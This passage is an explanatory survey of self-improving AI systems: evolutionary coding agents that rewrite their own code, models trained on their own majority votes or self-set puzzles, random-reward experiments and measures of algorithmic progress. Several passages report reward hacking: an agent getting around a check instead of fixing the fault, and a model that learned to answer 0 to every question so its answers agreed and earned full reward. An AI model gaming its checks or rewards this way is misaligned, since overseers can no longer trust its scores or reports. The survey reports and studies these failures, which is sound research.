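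*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the individual steps in 121 runs of four evolutionary systems. In a typical mathematics run of 100 rounds, the final program was only six edits away from the starting program. Most of the budget went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. About 30% of the lines the language models added were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit had deleted.

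The models' most common edits changed numerical settings, such as the size of a step or the number of attempts. Edits to a program's overall design were less common but more likely to raise the score. To find out how much of the progress was just tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted their settings with Bayesian optimization, a standard method for tuning numbers with few trials, using 24 evaluations per program. The tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of 15 comparisons.

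The largest gain was on the Heilbronn problem. One evolutionary run had scored 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning a program from the middle of that run raised the score to 0.886. This run had done unusually badly, so the gain isn't typical. But even on the task where evolution has its clearest advantage, a language model can use many compute-intensive edits to make adjustments that an ordinary optimizer makes better.

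## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve can improve many kinds of program, but people still write AlphaEvolve's own code. A coding agent combines a language model with ordinary code that gives the model instructions, tools for reading and changing files, and a procedure to follow. An agent that is good enough at programming can edit this code, and the edited agent can then make the next edit. This loop might speed up over time, because an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself.

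### Replacing a proof with a test

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself. It searches for a mathematical proof that changing its code would increase its expected future reward, and makes the change only if it finds one. *Goedel Machines* argues that these rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits on mathematical proof that the logician Kurt Gödel discovered.

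Nobody can produce such proofs in advance for agents that use language models. A new tool for searching code, for example, might help one model and hinder another. Instead of requiring a proof, the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the change and then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark. Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms, was one of the two senior researchers.

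Replacing the proof with a benchmark test makes the method practical but removes the guarantee that a change will help. A proof would cover a change's effect on all later rewrites, while a benchmark measures only how well the agent currently does on a sample of tasks. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks will also get better at rewriting itself, since that is a coding task too.

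### One cycle

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single agent that has two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from its archive of agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
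4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent depends on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has. If agent $i$ solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ working children, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

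and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. Suppose the archive holds three agents. A solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, B solves 40% and has none, and C solves 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the system picks A 24% of the time, B 65% and C 11%. This gives weak agents an occasional chance to produce something useful.

### The results of 80 iterations

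Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixes real problems reported in Python projects by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot has programming exercises in six languages. The best agent raised the score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%, about the same as the best human-designed, open-source agent whose result the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

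The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost $350, and about half of the children could still edit code, so evaluation probably made up most of the cost.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The Polyglot scores in this table are for the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
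|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad edit made every later improvement harder. The full method could recover from bad edits, and two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. Some successful lineages in Avida also went through harmful mutations before they evolved the hardest logic function.

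Self-modification made a smaller difference. When the starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 30 for the full method. That 11-point gap is the best evidence that agents got better at improving agents, but the budgets weren't equal. The full method cost $22,000, while the versions without self-modification and without the archive cost about $10,000 each. Extra money might not have helped the version without self-modification much, because its progress slowed early. On Polyglot, the full method solved only 5 more tasks out of 50 than that version did.

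The best Polyglot agent's score fell from 38% on the search tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent's stayed at about 14%. One would expect this drop from picking the best of many noisy scores. The gain seems repeatable, since three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7% on the search tasks with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### New tools, same model

The agents rewrote their tools and workflow. They changed the editing tool so that it could show selected lines and replace specific text, instead of always handling the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one. This method resembles independent sampling, so part of the gain may come from using more compute on each task. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although the most expensive agents weren't always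 the best.

The language model itself, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench, never changed. The system also couldn't change how it chose parents or tested children. In principle, an agent could rewrite the code that trains its model, but the researchers left this for later because it would take far more compute.

Changing the model can have as large an effect as evolving the code. The evolved Polyglot agent scored 30.7% with OpenAI's o3-mini, while the starting agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evolved agent scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so almost none of the benefit of evolution carried over to that model.

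On SWE-bench, by contrast, the starting agent solved only 19.0% of the tasks with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. So poor tools can limit what a good model achieves, and evolution can fix them. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, but the agent evolved on Polyglot improved only from 20.0% to 24.5% on SWE-bench. Both benchmarks test programming, so neither result shows that the gains carry over to other subjects.

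Newer models soon overtook the evolved agent's score on SWE-bench. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that began with an agent using GPT-5 mini, a small model released a few months after the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. This agent solved 53.2% of the full SWE-bench Verified before any evolution. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later self-improvement method that reached 78.3% on a 60-task subset with a 35-billion-parameter model. These figures come from different sets of tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

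OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the same model from start to finish, so leaked answers alone don't explain its gain, but they make comparisons between models less reliable.

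Agents might also have exploited the scoring, because o1 had access to the hidden tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and found no sign that agents had memorised answers. Sakana AI, which took part in the work, has separately reported an agent that got around a check instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

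An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between the scores the Darwin Gödel Machine uses and the best result among each agent's descendants was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. This weakens the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself.

Their Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its whole family. It adds up all the tests that the agent and its descendants have passed and divides by the number they have taken:

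$$\text{family score} = \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed}}.$$

Suppose each agent takes 20 tests. Agent A passes 12, and its two children pass 8 and 6. Agent B passes 8, and its two children pass 11 and 13. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor A as the next parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B, because B's family has passed 53% of its tests and A's only 43%. Its choice is partly random, especially when a family has taken few tests. A version of the family pass rate that left out the most closely related results had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's result.

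The name reflects a proof by Wang and colleagues that a system that knew the true value of each family could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that finding proofs takes no resources and that every edit takes the same amount. The actual system can only estimate each family's value from the tests so far, so it isn't guaranteed to make those choices.

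The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each child agent on a whole batch of tasks, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine can stop after a few failures and test a more promising one instead. It adds an agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, reaches the number of agents. With 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents, or an average of 15 tests each.

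Wang and colleagues compared the two systems using the same starting agent, models and number of tests:

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset, starting from 40.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| CPU-hours | 1,231 | 517 |
| Polyglot, starting from 20.3% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| CPU-hours | 2,385 | 347 |

The differences in accuracy amount to about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. Processor time fell much more, by factors of 2.4 and 6.9. Part of that reduction comes from keeping processors busy instead of making them wait for a whole batch to finish. CPU-hours exclude the computation inside the language models, so the reduction in total compute could be smaller.

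In a larger experiment with 8,000 tests on the full SWE-bench Verified, the GPT-5 mini agent improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, it improved from 34.8% to 40.1%. A leading human-designed agent using the same model scored 39.6%. Replacing GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5 then raised the evolved agent's score to 48.8%, a gain of 8.7 points, compared with 5.3 from evolution.

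### Editing the improvement procedure

Both systems rely on coding being useful for self-improvement. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't necessarily get better at rewriting itself. In *Hyperagents* (2026), work done at Meta, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove this limit. A hyperagent contains the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes improvements, and it can edit both. The researchers kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and its method of choosing parents.

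On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the earlier system. The researchers also evolved them for two other tasks, running each method five times for 100 iterations. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking, but their final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median scores on held-out tests:

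| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by people to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 71% on paper decisions is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing would get about half of the decisions right, so the hyperagent beat chance by roughly 21 points. It also beat a human-designed reviewing agent, which scored 63%.

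The robot result shows some ability to handle a new goal. Hyperagents usually wrote rewards that made the robot jump, whereas the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote ones that only made it stand tall. The hyperagents' advantage over the adapted system wasn't statistically significant on either task. Matching it is still useful because the hyperagents didn't need people to customise the improvement procedure for each task.

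### Whether the learned procedure transfers

To test whether hyperagents had learned something general about improvement, the researchers moved them to a third task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They fixed the improvement procedure and let it produce new agents for 50 iterations:

| Carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
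| Task-solving code | 0.10 |
| Improvement procedure | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

So the procedure transferred, but the task skills mostly didn't. Without being told to, the hyperagents had added features to the procedure, including a memory of what earlier agents had tried and a record of which changes had raised the score, much as a human engineer would probably keep notes.

The starting agent again scored zero because it answered in the wrong format. The hyperagents had already faced this problem in paper review, so part of what they carried over may be the ability to find and fix such faults, which is a much narrower skill than knowing how to improve an agent in any subject.

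A longer experiment suggests that the learned procedure saves time more than it raises the final result. When hyperagents could keep editing the procedure for 200 iterations, those that started with experience from the earlier tasks reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also had an experienced hyperagent modify a strong human-designed grader, which raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. They acknowledge that none of this establishes self-accelerating improvement.

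### More steps, larger models and plateaus

In *Position*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose an "evolution-scaling hypothesis" that a system's capacity to adapt grows with the compute used to evolve it. They regard this as a third way to use compute, alongside training a model and running it for longer on each task. They argue that a system that keeps failing to read a new file format can use compute once to write a tool and then reuse it, instead of having to work out the format every time.

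Extra compute could allow more evolution steps or a larger model to make the edits, and these could have quite different effects. The hyperagent experiments give some evidence about the effect of more steps. An inherited procedure reached 63% on mathematics grading after 50 iterations. Continuing for 200 iterations, with the procedure open to further edits, gave 64%, so four times as many steps added almost nothing, although the two experiments weren't identical.

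There is less evidence about the size of the editing model. Wang and colleagues reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with GPT-5 making the edits and GPT-5 mini attempting SWE-bench tasks. The score rose by 13 points, compared with 30 in the original run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rerun used far fewer tests and started from a higher score, so it doesn't show that better models are worse at editing. But a stronger model may leave fewer faults for evolution to fix.

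A simple model shows why progress would level off. Suppose the language model could solve a fraction $c$ of the tasks with ideal tools and instructions, and the starting agent solves $s_0$. If each successful edit removes a fraction $r$ of the remaining gap, the score after $t$ such edits is

$$s_t = c - (c-s_0)(1-r)^t.$$

With $s_0 = 20\%$, $c = 60\%$ and $r = 0.25$, the first five successful edits raise the score to about 50%, and the next five add only 7 points. More steps bring the score closer to $c$, but only a better model can raise $c$. The real ceiling is unknown, and a new way of using the model could raise the score more than earlier edits did.

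The search can also stall before reaching any such ceiling. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Organon* that strategies with rapid early gains often concentrate later effort on a narrow family of solutions. Their agent looks for signs of this during a run and can rewrite its own search strategy, memory and diagnostic tools, but not the official evaluator. On ten difficult programming tasks, its average held-out performance was 20.5% better than that of EvoX, one of the evolutionary methods in the token-cost comparisons.

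This is evidence that some plateaus come from the search procedure and that an agent can get past them, but Organon's budget counts programs instead of tokens, so part of its advantage could come from the extra compute it uses to study and rewrite itself.

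## Language models that score their own answers

Some researchers train a language model on scores that it helps to produce, whereas coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine leave their language model unchanged. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The three main ways to get these scores without human labels depend on the model to very different degrees.

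*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues, used a model to judge its own answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) explains that these judgments became the preferences the model trained on. In majority-vote training, the model answers each question many times and the most common answer counts as correct, so the score still comes entirely from the model. In *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 project, the model creates its own programming puzzles, but Python determines whether the solutions are correct.

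### Why a model can learn from its own judgments

A language model can learn from scoring its own answers because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. A model that recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them can therefore train on the answers it judges to be good.

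The generation-verification gap measures this advantage as the accuracy of the answers a model's check selects minus the accuracy of its answers in general. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues that majority voting should keep providing a useful training signal as long as this gap stays positive.

Voting can produce a gap because it averages out random errors. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one with probability $p$, independently each time. With an odd number of answers, $N$, the chance that the majority is right is

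$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k},$$

which approaches 1 as $N$ grows if $p$ is above a half, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. If $p$ is below a half, it approaches zero:

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

A model given equal numbers of these two kinds of question gets half of them right with or without voting, so its gap is zero. Real questions often have many possible wrong answers, so the right answer can win with far less than half of the votes. But voting over 25 answers won't supply a fact the model lacks, such as when an obscure poet was born.

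Training also closes the gap between the accuracy of single answers and that of majority votes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. If the model gives the right answer 50% of the time and two wrong ones 30% and 20% of the time, its accuracy on that question rises towards 100%. If the right answer is the 30% one, its accuracy falls towards zero. On a fixed set of questions, this training can make single answers about as accurate as the original model's votes. After that, all the answers agree and the model learns nothing more from them. New questions can reopen the gap, which is a good reason to let the model write them.

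### Puzzles that a program can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained models that both set and solved their puzzles. Each puzzle is built from a program, an input and the output the program gives. The solver has to do one of three things:

1. Predict the output from the program and the input.
2. Find an input that makes the program give a particular output.
3. Write the program from a short description and several examples, with half of the examples held back to test it.

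Python runs each proposed program to find the correct output. It rejects programs that crash or use forbidden modules, and runs each one twice to check that the output doesn't change.

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with extra penalties for wrong or badly formatted responses. To score the setter, the model attempts each new puzzle eight times. If $s$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the setter's reward is

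$$r_{\text{set}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a puzzle that the model solves twice in eight attempts, $s = 0.25$ and the setter earns 0.75. For one that it solves six times, the setter earns 0.25. One success in eight earns the most, 0.875, but a puzzle that hard may well get no successes and earn nothing. If the true success rate is $p$, the setter's expected reward is

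$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8,$$

which peaks at 0.65 when $p$ is about 26%. So this rule favours harder puzzles than the 50% success rate at which a solver's scores vary most.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks that played no part in the training. The overall score is the average of the two subjects:

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain |
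|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

The larger Qwen models gained more overall because they improved more at mathematics, while gains in coding hardly depended on size. The models practised on programs and improved at competition mathematics, which is much wider transfer than AlphaZero showed.

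One of the paper's comparisons exaggerates the transfer, though. Models trained on human-written coding problems improved by an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics, compared with 10.9 and 15.2 for the two Absolute Zero models with 7 billion weights. But four of the six comparison models started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The other two started from the same coder model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still less than a third of the 15.2-point gain.

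The models also started with a lot of knowledge from earlier training. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general 7-billion-weight Qwen model with self-play, its overall score rose from 39.8 to 46.8. Qwen's developers had trained the same base model further with about a million examples, and their version scored 46.7. Matching that without any labelled data is impressive, but self-play didn't take the model further than ordinary training had.

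Learning to write puzzles contributed a fairly small part of the improvement. When the researchers prompted the model to write puzzles but trained it only to solve them, its overall score still rose to 45.4, achieving 80% of the full gain. With only output-prediction puzzles, the score was 43.3. Most of the gain seems to have come from the variety of puzzles and a reliable checker.

The runs were small, at 500 training steps each. If responses averaged 1,000 tokens, the run for the model with 14 billion weights took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of Grok 4's training compute.

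### R-Zero and its falling label accuracy

Most subjects have no equivalent of Python to check the answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without one. They started with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round has four steps:

1. The Challenger trains to write questions that divide the Solver.
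2. It writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. A filter keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. The Solver trains to give the labelled answers.

If a fraction $a$ of the Solver's answers match the most common one, the Challenger earns

$$1 - 2\left|a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble each other. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, seven earn 0.6 and ten earn nothing. The weakness of this reward is that a badly worded question can divide the Solver just as well as a hard one.

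Huang and colleagues also trained Absolute Zero on the same starting models. These are the average scores in their tables (the abstract gives somewhat different gains):

| Starting model | Mathematics: start, Absolute Zero, R-Zero | General reasoning: start, Absolute Zero, R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 42.6, 46.4, 49.9 | 26.3, 29.3, 31.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 48.6, 52.7, 53.7 | 32.0, 34.4, 34.5 |
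| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6, 27.2, 29.3 | 7.5, 16.0, 11.1 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.4, 36.6, 38.5 | 11.7, 18.4, 23.0 |

R-Zero did better than Absolute Zero in mathematics on all four models, but it had trained on mathematics while Absolute Zero trained on programs. Its lead in general reasoning, on three of the four models, is more surprising. Those tests cover many subjects, including graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. A model can improve without an external checker, at least for a few rounds.

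The labels got steadily worse, however. With GPT-4o's answers standing in for the truth, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate analysis of the model with 4 billion weights, with Gemini as the judge, followed a fourth round:

| Round | Correct labels | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 |
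| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 |

Part of the decline happened because the Challenger learned to write harder questions. The first-round Solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly and 47% of the third round's.

The GPT-4o data also give a rough measure of the generation-verification gap, assuming that the Solver labelled each set of questions before training on it, as the method prescribes. In the first round, the Solver's accuracy was 48% and its votes were 79% correct, a gap of 31 points. The gap was 16 points in the second round and 18 in the third. With 200 questions per round, the last two gaps are too close to distinguish, but the advantage from voting had roughly halved since the first round.

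Bad labels can't fully explain why the improvement ends. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the model with 4 billion kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. Larger models improved for longer, but every size tested eventually got worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output produces less varied output and amplifies its biases. Using separate models to set and answer the questions helped. When a single model did both, it peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct.

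Systems that ask questions about images have the same problem. In one called VisPlay, label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds, according to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026).

### When agreement replaces correctness

In a longer run, a model can learn to give the same final answer regardless of the question, which is a much easier way to make its attempts agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 3 billion weights that trained on science questions with majority voting. By step 846, it answered 0 to unrelated questions. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on every attempt, so the answers all matched and earned the full reward.

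This is a score exploit. The model could still solve the problem, but training had rewarded it for being predictable. Someone looking only at the reward would have thought the run was going perfectly.

Other researchers have found similar failures. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* among several papers in which label-free training collapsed, and says nobody has settled when such training works. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), performance under majority-vote training declined sharply on three Qwen models, including one with 8 billion weights. Comparing the answers to a question with the answers to a rephrased version kept the votes stable. A model that answered 0 to everything would still give matching answers to both versions, so the comparison makes this exploit harder to reach but doesn't rule it out.

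A model's existing tendencies also affect whether it finds an exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable scores, reports that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights resisted exploiting its reward even after the researchers prompted the behaviour, while Qwen models of similar size didn't. The review also points out that a model can't learn an exploit it is too weak to produce. More capable models may therefore need better evaluators.

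### Improvement under random rewards

R-Zero's scores rose in its third round although about half of the labels were wrong. Another result suggests that correct labels may not be responsible for all of the gains. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, on rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the Llama and OLMo 2 model families improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME competition.

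The review describes three competing explanations. The first is a bias in the training algorithm, which usually limits how much one update can raise or lower a probability, typically to 20% of its current value. A step with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the limit applies, while one with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%. This limit may let random rewards, which should otherwise cancel out, strengthen whatever the model already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which often helps it.

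The second explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen developers acknowledged possible contamination in their report.

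Other researchers think the strength of the starting model matters more than either. They calculate that the bias from the limit is too small to teach the model anything, and they also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 on random rewards and strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a mathematics problem, and the same happened with Qwen and Llama models. The rewards contained no information about correctness, so the instruction seems to have drawn out behaviour the model had already learned.

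True rewards did better than random ones in these experiments, and the gains from random rewards mostly didn't carry over, so the results don't show that rewards are useless. But a higher score on an old benchmark is poor evidence of self-improvement unless a run with random rewards does clearly worse.

### New abilities or existing ones

If random rewards can bring out an ability a model already has, self-scoring might mostly do that too. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues for the view that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a model already does, unless something broadens its exploration.

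One way to test whether training gave a model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable is to sample many independent answers from the original model. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90%, it becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. A new ability would mean solving problems that the original model couldn't solve however often it tried.

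Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with problems a model rarely solves because it learns from the model's own successes. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train two Llama models on questions that require combining several facts. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 4.0% to 2.1%, and the larger model's fell from 6.6% to 5.6%. If every question had a 4% chance of success per attempt, eight attempts at a question would all fail 72% of the time, leaving the model with nothing to learn from.

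Xu and colleagues instead use an evolutionary search that splices together parts of separate attempts. It also breaks each problem into smaller goals, so that a partly successful attempt can earn a score. They argue that splicing can produce answers the model would almost never write in a single attempt, and they report consistent gains from training on the results. This is good evidence that an evolutionary step can widen the range of answers a model learns from. But labelled answers determined which attempts counted as successes, so the model wasn't scoring itself.

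The evidence from Absolute Zero and R-Zero fits the sharpening view, that training brings out abilities a model already has, fairly well. The models improved within a few hundred training steps, in subjects their earlier training data had covered extensively. Neither paper shows whether the trained model can solve problems beyond the original model's reach. This matters for how quickly the method can produce general capabilities, because bringing out existing abilities takes little compute, but the gains must stop once those abilities have been fully brought out.

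### Longer runs and better anchors

Most of these experiments stop after three or four rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026), which uses no external data to train models that handle both text and images, ran for five. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights improved on visual mathematics from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds. Its average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 56.6%. This is encouraging, but two extra rounds are too few to show that the model would have avoided a decline, since R-Zero's larger models declined later than its smaller ones.

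A small amount of human data may help more than extra rounds. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) started with labels for easy problems that made up 10% of the data, then had the model label harder ones over three rounds. The quality of the model's labels rose instead of falling, and it outperformed a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on fully labeled data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) similarly gives R-Zero's Challenger a few human-written questions to imitate and mixes some into the Solver's training.

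Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues in Cambridge found that long searches stalled when they kept the evaluator fixed, because all the strong candidates scored about the same. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore evolves the evaluators along with the agents. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so it doesn't train the language model either. At widely spaced checkpoints, new evaluators compete with the current one on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. If a new evaluator wins convincingly, the system deletes the old evaluator's scores and ranks the agents again.

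They tested this on writing research papers, which has no automatic check, with a panel of four AI reviewers:

| Writer | Tokens used in the search | Average acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluator | 42.5 million | 21.8% |
| Evolving evaluator | 44.6 million | 38.8% |
| Evolving evaluator, longer search | 221.8 million | 40.5% |

Changing the evaluator added 17 points with almost the same number of tokens, while searching five times as long added less than 2. It is hard to say how good the papers were, though, because the reviewers' acceptance rates for the best writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%.

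A longer search helped more with mathematical proofs. The average score rose from 3.73 out of 7 after 37.9 million tokens to 4.33 after 88 million. A hand-designed system averaged 4.07 but produced more proofs that were fully correct. Iacob and colleagues call these early results from short runs. They also acknowledge that the known answers keep the evaluators' scores reliable but limit the evaluators to judging what those answers can measure.

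## How much of language-model progress came from compute

Iacob and colleagues could compare a better evaluator with a longer search because they changed only one at a time. There are few such comparisons in the history of language models. Developers have used more compute and improved their methods in the same years, so researchers have to work out afterwards how much each contributed.

### Measuring an idea in units of compute

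The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the function $f$ for which a new training method with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as an old one with compute $C$. If $f(C) = 3$, the new method needs a third of the compute. A method here means everything except the compute, including the architecture and the balance between model size and data.

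Most studies treat the gain as a single number. To see when that is right, suppose the old method's prediction error is $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new method's is $bC^{-\beta}$, after subtracting the error that no model can avoid. Setting $aC^{-\alpha} = b\,(C/f)^{-\beta}$ and solving for $f$ gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha = \beta$, the power of $C$ disappears and the gain is the same on every budget. If $\beta > \alpha$, the new method's error falls faster as compute grows, so the gain increases with the budget. Wu suspected that several of KataGo's improvements were scale-dependent in this way.

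### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. It comes from fitting a scaling law to models from 2012 to 2023. The equations treat each passing year as equivalent to increasing every model's size and training data by a constant percentage. The estimate covers only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

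This approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho has since called that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A critic argues that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, an argument Ho describes as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, $S$, and related it to training compute by

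$$S = k\ln C + b,$$

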